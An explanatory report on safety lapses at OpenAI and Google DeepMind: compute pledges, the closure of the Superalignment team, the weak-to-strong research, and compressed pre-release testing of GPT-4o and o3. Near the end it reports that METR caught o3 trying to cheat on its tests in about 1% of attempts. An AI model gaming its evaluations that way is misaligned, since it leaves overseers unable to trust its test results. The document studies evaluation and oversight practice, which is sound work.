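# Safety lapses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and what they show about research depth as a safeguard

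## What a deep research bench is, and what the labs had promised

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, a division of Google, makes the Gemini models. Both employ large groups of researchers who study how such models could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Both have also had safety lapses, meaning documented cases in which a lab broke a safety promise, skipped or shortened a check, or missed or overrode a warning. Governments, customers and others who have to take a lab's word about what it releases can use these cases to judge how much assurance they get from its having many of the best safety researchers.

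Even if a lab's staff understand a risk well, the people who decide on the launch may never hear of it, or may hear of it and go ahead anyway.

### Measuring research depth

Research depth means the number, skill and published output of a lab's safety researchers, and the computing power available to them. Skill is hard to measure, so in practice people count staff, papers and chips.

The best paper count comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit, which is concerned with large-scale risks from technology, graded nine AI companies. The institute's staff took a list of technical safety papers that Zach Stein-Perlman compiled for his project AI Lab Watch and extended it to the end of May 2026. For computing power, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that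 would supply the same capacity. Staff numbers are the weakest of the three. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary of the column, puts the tally at about 373 people out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

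| Measure | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety papers, January 2023 to May 2026 | 28 | 40 | Future of Life Institute |
| Computing power of the whole lab, end of 2025, in H100-equivalents (90% interval) | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) | 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million) | Epoch AI |
| Safety staff | roughly 200 | no separate figure | Mentat |

The figure of 200 is hard to interpret because nobody has defined what counts as a safety role, and alignment research is a different job from policy work or policing user abuse. The Future of Life Institute asked both labs for a headcount, but neither gave one. OpenAI instead listed eight subteams and projects, and that list soon became outdated. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that one of the two leaders named in the list was leaving, and the status of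 one of the teams, Preparedness, has been in dispute since August, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Comparing the two labs by staff is harder still. Epoch AI cautions in its company database that many OpenAI employees hold support jobs whose counterparts at Google sit outside the AI division. Google's safety work has no clear boundary either. Shah and Farquhar (2026), writing for Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe work on severe risks as now spread across a huge number of Google teams. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts 604 full-time technical safety workers across the whole field. Dividing the four labs' count by this one would not show that they employ most of the field, because the two counts use different definitions.

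Papers are easier to count but are weaker evidence about releases. OpenAI had only two in 2023, twelve in 2024 and nine in 2025, so a few departures or a stricter publication policy could change the yearly count a lot. The count also misses some of the most relevant work. Shah and Farquhar write that most of their team's work on developing safeguards is unpublished. They also explain that the team used to avoid Gemini's day-to-day priorities because these seemed poor analogies for future risks, and only recently turned to getting its alignment work into the product. Even an excellent paper from the earlier period could have had no bearing on what Google was releasing at the time.

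Epoch AI's estimates of computing power combine research, training and service to users, and don't give a separate figure for safety. OpenAI did once promise its safety team, Superalignment, 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023.

### From training to release

Several groups work on a new model before its public release. In pre-training, the first stage, the model learns from a very large amount of raw text and gains broad ability, but it does not yet have a consistent way of answering users. The engineers who run the training see the first signs of what the model can do, and management decides whether the run continues.

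Post-training then shapes how the model answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a faulty ChatGPT update, describes this stage in unusual detail. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then has the model write answers to prompts, scores them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. The people who set the weights therefore know things that a safety researcher on another team may not. At Google DeepMind, Shah and Farquhar describe safety researchers working closely with the Gemini teams at this stage, which suggests that they have to persuade the people who build the product and cannot simply overrule them.

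Internal evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. As of May 2025, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding and chat, had experienced staff spend hours with each model in what it calls "vibe checks", and tried promising versions on a small number of users. Only some of its checks could block a launch, and those dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for deception and for hallucination, the confident invention of facts, more to track progress. A researcher could therefore measure such a fault accurately and have no formal way to delay the launch. In the post describing these checks, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as launch-blocking too.

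A low score on a test for dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to get a high one, an effort specialists call elicitation. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had tested "helpful-only" versions of GPT-5.5, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, but had not trained a version specially to excel at dangerous tasks. It considers this the right test for a model whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on its own servers. OpenAI also uses staff and outsiders for red teaming, a looser search for similar problems in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully.

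Lab staff often get a model well before customers do. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that external safety tests had finished only after broad internal use had begun. That is late if the concern is what a capable model might do inside the company's own systems. OpenAI runs a monitoring system over its internal coding agents, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring.

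Third-party evaluators are outside bodies that test a lab's models, such as the nonprofit METR or the UK AI Security Institute. They are independent, but the lab decides what they see, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind gives them a veto. OpenAI gave some of its testers the helpful-only model, while Google DeepMind's testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro worked with the safety filters for their subject switched off. Both labs capped the number of queries. OpenAI's testers need its approval to publish what they found before release, and Google DeepMind published its own summary of its testers' findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a closer arrangement that began in November 2026, in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce assess OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

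The company's leaders decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks and makes a recommendation, which leadership can override. The Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives.

The last step is the published report, called a model card or, in its usually longer form, a system card, in which the developer describes the model's tests, limits and risks. Outsiders learn most of what they know about a model's testing from this document, and each lab has the final say over its contents. The card may not describe exactly the model that users get. Google DeepMind acknowledged "very minor" fine-tuning changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and release, which the model card summary did not mention. According to its 2025 post,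 OpenAI reserves public system cards for "big new launches". For other updates, it relies partly on iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and correcting the problems that turn up in use.

### The promises

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Two of the eight commitments in the White House's text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), matter most here. The companies promised internal and external red teaming for all major public releases within scope, covering biological and cyber risks among others. They also promised to publish reports on all significant new models within scope, including the safety evaluations they had run and the results of adversarial testing.

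The wording is open to dispute on two points. The first is which models count. The commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and the examples given are 2023 models such as GPT-4. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, take the frontier to mean the state of the art at the time of each release. On that reading, the commitments would not cover a strong model that was less powerful than a rival's. If the frontier were fixed in 2023, they would cover almost every later flagship.

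The reporting commitment also has no deadline, so a lab that publishes weeks after launch can argue that it has met the literal terms. Critics can point to the document's introduction, which describes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public" and lists publication of test results as part of that duty. Their reading seems to fit the purpose better, since a report can help people decide whether to use a model only if they have it when they decide. But the introduction is not one of the numbered commitments, and nobody was appointed to settle such disputes. Fortune (2023) noted at the time that the companies had not specified who would audit them or hold them to account.

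The labs made a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy, lists sixteen signatories, including Google and OpenAI. These commitments were also voluntary but went further. Each company promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, assess its models against them, and explain what it would do if a model crossed one. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold.

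The timing here was firmer in places. Companies promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to assess risks before deployment. They promised to assess risks before and during training only "as appropriate", a phrase that occurs four times in the commitments. They also promised to be publicly transparent about how they did all this, except where transparency would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company would judge that proportion for itself. There was already some reason to doubt such voluntary promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cited a Politico report that three of four developers had yet to give Britain's AI safety institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at the previous summit.

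The safety frameworks turn these general promises into rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Under its Preparedness Framework, which it rewrote in April 2025, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. It also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protection.

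Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which reached version 3.1 in April 2026, sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could pose severe risks. Shah and Farquhar regard the framework as substantially stronger than it was, with clearer expectations for safeguards and a section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The Future of Life Institute traced how the commitment to pause weakened. In the first version, Google DeepMind wrote that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" in certain cases. In the second, it wrote that its response "may involve" doing so, and from the third onwards it dropped the commitment. Both accounts can be right, because the framework came to cover more risks in more detail while binding the company less firmly to stop.

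### Grades of evidence

The strongest evidence about what happens inside a lab is the company's own admission, because companies rarely admit to mistakes they didn't make. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 post that launching the faulty update "was the wrong call", which settles whether the launch was a mistake. A company still chooses what to leave out of an admission, though. Public documents, such as commitments and dated model cards, are good evidence of what a lab promised and when it published, but they rarely reveal what staff argued about beforehand.

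Testimony from named people can fill that gap. They put their reputations behind what they say, but they may also have a grievance or a stake. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the researchers warned that their dismissal would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI defended the decision. Both sides agree that the dismissals happened but dispute what they mean. Readers cannot weigh an anonymous source's motives and have to trust a journalist's judgement of the source, so anonymous testimony is stronger when several people tell the same story or a document supports it.

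An allegation made in court can seem better established than it is. The wrongful-death suits against OpenAI and Google, for example, include claims that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. Those claims remain one side's account until a court rules or the company concedes. However, an internal document attached to a filing can be good evidence regardless of how the case ends.

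## July 2023 to October 2024: OpenAI's Superalignment team and its closure

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the White House published the voluntary commitments. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and then chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act as people intend, and the team had to work out how to do this for systems much smarter than any person. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), Sutskever and Leike wrote that such a "superintelligence" could arrive within the decade and that OpenAI had no solution for steering or controlling one. They aimed to solve the core technical problems in four years.

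### The plan and the 20% pledge

In 2023, developers usually aligned a model by having people compare its answers, then training it to give more of the kind they preferred. That works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model wrote a million lines of intricate code, nobody could check whether it was safe to run.

The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human at alignment research, then use vast computing power to have such systems do most of the research. To trust the first one, the team would need a way to train it on tasks that people can't grade, and automated searches for bad behaviour. It also meant to deliberately train some models to misbehave, to test whether its methods caught the misbehaviour.

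The Superalignment team's work concerned future models. OpenAI described it as additional to other staff's existing work on the safety of ChatGPT, so closing the team did not by itself remove a check on any release.

In the announcement, OpenAI also promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Leike wrote in a tweet, quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), that "20% of compute is not a small amount". But the pledge covered only a share of the compute OpenAI had already secured, which is less than the wording may seem to promise.

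OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date" in July 2023, so later purchases would not increase the amount it owed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it had secured 100,000 chips by then. The promised share would be 20,000 chips. If OpenAI had 500,000 chips four years later, those 20,000 would be 4% of the total, and providing them would still fulfill the promise.

It was also unclear how OpenAI would spread the 20% over the four years. According to a person familiar with the team's work, cited in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year or 5% a year for four years. OpenAI could even have provided 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the total in the last. On that reading, nobody could have shown before 2027 that the company had broken its promise.

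OpenAI promised the 20% of compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", not to the Superalignment team alone. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" and expected many other teams to contribute, so it could fairly count their work on the same problem toward the 20%. It would be harder to justify counting routine safety work on ChatGPT, which the announcement treated as a separate effort.

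### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team published its best-known result in December 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wanted to study how people might supervise superhuman models, although no such models existed yet. They used a small AI model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system. They then tested whether the large model could learn from the small one's flawed teaching and outperform it.

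There was some reason to hope so. A large model has already learned a great deal in pre-training, so its teacher may only need to point it to the right task. But the large model might also learn to copy the teacher, including its mistakes.

The researchers first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and measured its accuracy, the weak score. The small model then labelled a fresh set of examples, getting some of them wrong. The researchers trained the large model on these labels and tested it against the correct answers, which gave the weak-to-strong score. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with good teaching. They called that score the strong ceiling. The measure they cared about was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

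PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling score − weak score)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of the questions right and the large model gets 90% when it learns from correct answers, a gap of 30 points. If the large model gets 75% after learning from the small one, it has recovered 15 of those points, and the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than the small one, and a PGR of 1 means that it did as well as it does with correct answers.

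Burns and colleagues ran the experiment with models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much computing power in pre-training as the smallest. They used 22 standard language tests, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, as well as chess puzzles and reward modelling. In reward modelling, a model learns to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. OpenAI used such reward models to train ChatGPT.

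| Task | PGR after plain training on the weak labels | PGR with the best added method |
|---|---|---|
| Language tests | about 50% for GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher | nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest teachers, over 40% where teacher and student were close in size | higher, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | roughly 10%, and almost never over 20% | higher by roughly 10–20% |

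The large gain on the language tests came from a change to the training objective. Ordinary training penalises the student whenever it departs from the teacher's label. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for being confident in its own prediction, even where the teacher disagrees, and the student then copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In chess, results improved when the smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which then taught the next. For reward modelling, the researchers first trained the student on the text of the conversations, without labels showing which answers people had preferred.

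No method worked well on every task, and the results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to how OpenAI aligned its product. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI published their conclusion that the standard method of training on human preferences, which was also the company's main alignment technique, would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

They also acknowledged that the experiment might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what a human would say, so they may copy a human supervisor's errors more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4 was also pre-trained on a great deal of human writing, which most likely included questions much like those in the tests. A superhuman model's most important knowledge may not appear in any human writing, which could make it harder to draw out. The researchers called their methods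 proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a short summary for a general audience, was more optimistic. It said that a GPT-2-level model could bring out "most of GPT-4's capabilities", which fits the results for the language tests but not for the reward models.

Later results have been mixed. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried a range of methods on other models, and only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of helping consistently. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of the model Claude Opus 4.6 raised the PGR on a pair of small models to 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers, but the copies' best method produced no statistically significant gain on a production model.

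This was strong research for a team five months old. It let others measure a problem that people had mostly argued about in theory, and the researchers released their code. The work needed many expensive training runs on OpenAI's largest models, as well as private ChatGPT data that no outside academic had.

### May 2024: the resignations and the closure

By the time the paper came out, the team had in practice lost one of its two leaders. In November 2023 Sutskever, then on OpenAI's board, voted with others to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever formally remained an employee but never came back to work or helped direct the team again.

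In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two of the paper's twelve authors, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner later disputed this, saying the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety, which he had checked for sensitive material before asking outside researchers for comments.

Sutskever announced in mid-May 2024 that he was leaving, and Leike resigned within days. Their public statements were very different. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, quote Sutskever as "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.

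Leike gave his reasons in a thread on X on 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, that they had "reached a breaking point", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". CNN (2024) quoted him as saying that his team had been "sailing against the wind" in recent months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He did not give a figure for the team's compute or accuse OpenAI of breaking the 20% pledge.

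The same day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team. Kahn reported that about 25 people remained on the team and that the company told them it was reassigning them to other work. The team had lasted ten months of its planned four years.

The more serious claim about compute appeared four days later. About six anonymous sources familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They said it instead got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary quarterly budget. Researchers at OpenAI could ask for extra "flex" capacity between budget meetings, but the sources said that managers routinely turned the team down. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the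 decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

These accounts deserve considerable weight, because several people told much the same story and Leike had already said part of it under his own name. Still, the sources may have been colleagues with a shared grievance, and they disagreed about how the problems with compute developed. Five said the problems got worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, which would suggest that the team suffered for Sutskever's part in it. One said the problems had been there from the beginning. If that person was right, even a cofounder in good standing and a public promise had not been enough to secure the team's compute.

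It is also hard to say whether OpenAI broke the pledge as written. The sources said the team got far less than 20%, but an even split over four years would have given it only 5% a year, and it is unclear from Kahn's report whether it got that much. OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the compute later, or counted other teams' work. It didn't make either argument to Kahn, and it gave no figures of its own. It seems fairly clear that the company made a public promise without telling the team how it would be measured, and then refused many of the team's requests.

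The sources had reason to stay anonymous. Kahn reported that departing staff had to sign agreements never to criticise OpenAI, and that anyone who refused or broke the agreement could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. He also said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and was changing the paperwork. Others who left that spring may have stayed silent because of these agreements, so their silence is weak evidence of what they thought.

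### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI said its other research efforts would absorb the team's work, according to Quartz. Wired reported that John Schulman, another cofounder, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models. He already helped run the team responsible for post-training, so he would now oversee both long-term safety research and much of ChatGPT's behavior.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike on X on 18 May. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) quotes them as saying that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy". They thanked Leike and accepted that OpenAI would have to do more on safety as its models became more powerful. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took their post to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on making future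 models safe. The passages that he and Quartz quoted contain no response to Leike's point about compute.

Later that month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise on critical safety decisions across all its projects, and gave it 90 days to review the company's processes. Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman would lead it. Such a committee may well have more influence over a launch than a research team does. But it does no research, and it could hardly be an independent check on the chief executive while he led it.

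In a post on X on 1 August, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and that it had said so the previous July. But the 2023 promise was about superintelligence, and OpenAI had described the safety of its current products as additional work. Under the new version, the filters that stop ChatGPT from explaining how to make a weapon could count towards the 20%. The new promise may have covered more chips, since it no longer mentioned a base fixed in 2023, but OpenAI could keep it without using any of its computing resources on superintelligence safety.

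### Departures up to October 2024

Researchers kept leaving through the summer. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until April, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on AGI safety were left. "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up," he said.

His figure is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left, and he didn't claim to know why everyone had gone. It is not a count of the Superalignment team, which still had about 25 members when it closed, so the two numbers can't be combined. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems", but did not offer another figure. Goldman's list of ten names, including Sutskever and Leike, does support the general picture.

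The list also shows that the weak-to-strong paper's first author, Collin Burns, had left by then, as had his co-authors Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu. With Sutskever, Leike and the two researchers dismissed in April, seven of the paper's twelve authors were gone within nine months of publication. The paper still counts towards OpenAI's published output on safety, but most of the people who knew how to take the work further were no longer there.

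Schulman, who had taken over the alignment work in May, left in August for the rival lab Anthropic, as Leike had done before him. He wrote publicly on X that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. He said he was not leaving for lack of support, since OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in alignment. Schulman was in a position to know, so his statement counts against the view that the company had simply stopped caring. Still, the new arrangement had lost its leader in less than three months.

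Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. He also conceded that some of his friends had moved to other teams after the closure and that OpenAI let them work on similar projects there.

OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team next. The team's job was to consider whether OpenAI and the world could cope with the technology the company was trying to build. Rosie Campbell, a former member, testified in May 2026 that the team had worried especially about a few companies controlling too much of the world's AI capability, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site. She was a witness for Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI who was suing the company for abandoning its charitable mission. The jury found for OpenAI, according to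 KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026).

Miles Brundage, the senior adviser who led the team's work, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving after six years. He wrote on his Substack that he wanted to work on questions that concerned the whole industry, to be and seem less biased, and to publish more freely. He thought it reasonable for a company to review what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but the constraints had become too much.

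Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. His post was much friendlier than Leike's, and he encouraged others to work at the company. He also announced that the team was breaking up. Its economists would join OpenAI's new chief economist, and the rest would go to other teams. Some of its projects would move to a new group called Mission Alignment. This was the second time in about five months that OpenAI had reassigned a safety team's members after the team's leader left.

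### Separate teams and integrated ones

There is a serious case for what OpenAI did. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered the argument that safety researchers may achieve more inside the main research organisation than "cloistered" in their own unit, though he granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who work alongside the people training a model hear about problems earlier and can change how it is trained. Google DeepMind's safety team later moved closer to the Gemini teams for much the same reason.

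The main advantage of a separate team is supposed to be a budget that nobody else can spend. OpenAI had publicly promised the Superalignment team a specific share of its compute, but by most accounts the team still couldn't get it. Being separate did make the shortfall easier to see. Reporters could ask whether the team had received its promised share, and its leader could resign and say that it was short of compute. Once OpenAI spread the work across the company, outsiders had no obvious way to check how much of it was still going on.

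A separate team can also choose questions that are of no use to the next product. A group with a release date to meet probably wouldn't spend months studying whether GPT-2 could teach GPT-4. Altman and Brockman's preference for testing current models was reasonable enough, but it leaves researchers less time for problems that those models don't yet have. According to Kokotajlo, some of the reassigned researchers continued similar work. They did so because their new managers allowed it, and managers under pressure can withdraw that permission.

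The team's influence seems to have depended on Sutskever. Kahn's sources said he was the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for compute. When he lost that standing, for reasons that had little to do with the quality of the research, the team was left with no formally guaranteed allocation and nowhere to appeal a refusal. Researchers moved into larger groups would lack these protections too, so in this respect the closure may have done less harm than it appeared to.

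The best example of what integration can achieve came in August 2026, when Constantin (2026) reported, in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, that OpenAI had paused some frontier training and was adding safety monitoring that required about 20% more compute. A separate research team could hardly have imposed that overhead on the rest of the company. The 2023 pledge was also for 20%, but it was meant for research on how to supervise systems too capable for people to check, whereas the overhead comes from monitoring systems OpenAI already has. The monitoring also came too long after the 2024 reassignments to be credited to them, particularly as OpenAI reorganised its safety staff again in 2026.

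Integration suited the AGI Readiness team less well than it suited specialists in training methods, who can do useful work in almost any research group. The team's main question was whether OpenAI was ready for what it was building, and a product group has no natural reason to ask that and some reason not to. Brundage decided he could pursue such questions more freely outside the company, and Campbell left about a month after him.

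## May 2024 to April 2025: less time for testing before release

The Superalignment team studied problems that OpenAI's models did not yet have. Other staff tested the models OpenAI was about to release, and from the spring of 2024 some of them complained that they had too little time. Even excellent testers will miss dangers that take longer to find than the time they are given.

### One week for GPT-4o

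OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024 was its first big chance to apply the original version of its Preparedness Framework. In July the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's checks for catastrophic risk into a single week, despite complaints from employees. Three anonymous people familiar with the matter said that some of the safety team had felt pressure to meet a launch date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began.

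A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also unnamed, confirmed the figure of one week. He said a week was enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it.

He also described how the team had prepared. In April he had agreed with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team did dry runs and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that time to analyse the results would be limited.

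The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour because it meant a bad result need not delay the launch, which gave managers less reason to explain one away. But the plan could help only if the problem emerged within the week and the advisers had time to recognise it. The party is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the employees who complained also expected the model to pass.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work and would allow more time in future. William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned in February, spoke under his own name and described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. He left before the GPT-4o tests, so his account suggests the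 problem was older than that launch.

### The claims about o3

On 10 April 2025, a Financial Times report on the testing of o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, cast doubt on Held's promise of more time. Eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that normally took several months, according to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), a repost of a ZDNET article. The newspaper compared this with GPT-4, which testers had up to six months to evaluate, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. One person recalled that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

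The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two other claims the newspaper made. The first was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model saved during development, then kept changing the model before release. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

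The second claim concerned fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrow set of examples. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning models to test how much they could help a determined person do something like make a biological weapon. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

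OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, six days later. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had tested earlier checkpoints of both for 15 days. A later article in The Decoder said the evaluation took three weeks. METR said it did the evaluation in "a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported that METR expected more effort to produce higher scores.

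TechCrunch later clarified that METR had not meant that it had less time to test o3 than o1, OpenAI's previous major reasoning model. Many readers had taken METR's remark as confirmation that testing time was shrinking. All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model* preserves the clarification. METR's testing time had not fallen steadily in any case. When GPT-4.5 was released in February 2025, METR noted that it had received a checkpoint only a week before launch.

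The system card partly supports the Financial Times' report about checkpoints. METR's results came from earlier versions, but OpenAI also gave its outside assessors the final release candidates. In its own tests, OpenAI evaluated intermediate versions and then ran a last round of automated tests on the release candidates. The card does not make clear how much of the slower human testing OpenAI repeated on those candidates.

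The card is weaker evidence against the newspaper's report on fine-tuning. OpenAI wrote that it had used "custom post-training" on o3, and gave a "helpful-only" version as an example. Removing refusals shows what a model can already explain, but not how much specialised training could improve it. OpenAI was still not doing such training with GPT-5.5 in 2026, so the newspaper's sources seem to have been right about the practice.

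The reported times measure different things:

| Model | Reported time | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | up to six months | the whole period available to testers before release | Financial Times, via Windows Central |
| GPT-4o | one week | OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risk | Washington Post, via the Sun Journal |
| GPT-4.5 | one week | the time between METR's first access and release | METR |
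| o3 | "just days" | the time that some staff and outside testers said they had | Financial Times, via Jikguard |
| o3 | 15 days | METR's work on earlier checkpoints | OpenAI |

The figures suggest that several groups had much less time than the GPT-4 testers, although the models they were testing could do more. They do not show that OpenAI cut its testing from six months to a few days. An outside group may get a model for a week after staff have tested it for a month, and staff can run general safety tests throughout development but leave the catastrophic-risk tests until the end.

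### What more time buys

Testers need time to draw out what a model can do. If it fails a task, they have to find out whether it lacks the ability or the scaffold garbled its instructions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reviewed how labs give outsiders access. They concluded that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed.

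More time also allows more trials, which matter most for rare behaviour. Suppose that a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent test conversations is

P = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n

If a behaviour occurs in about one in 10,000 conversations, testers have about a 10% chance of seeing it in 1,000 conversations and about a 63% chance in 10,000. They need about 30,000 conversations to reach 95%. If the public then has ten million conversations a day with the model, the behaviour will occur about 1,000 times a day.

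METR detected o3 trying to cheat on its tests in roughly 1% of attempts. At that rate, 300 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, so 15 days of testing could easily be enough to find it, but may be far too short to find a fault a hundred times rarer.

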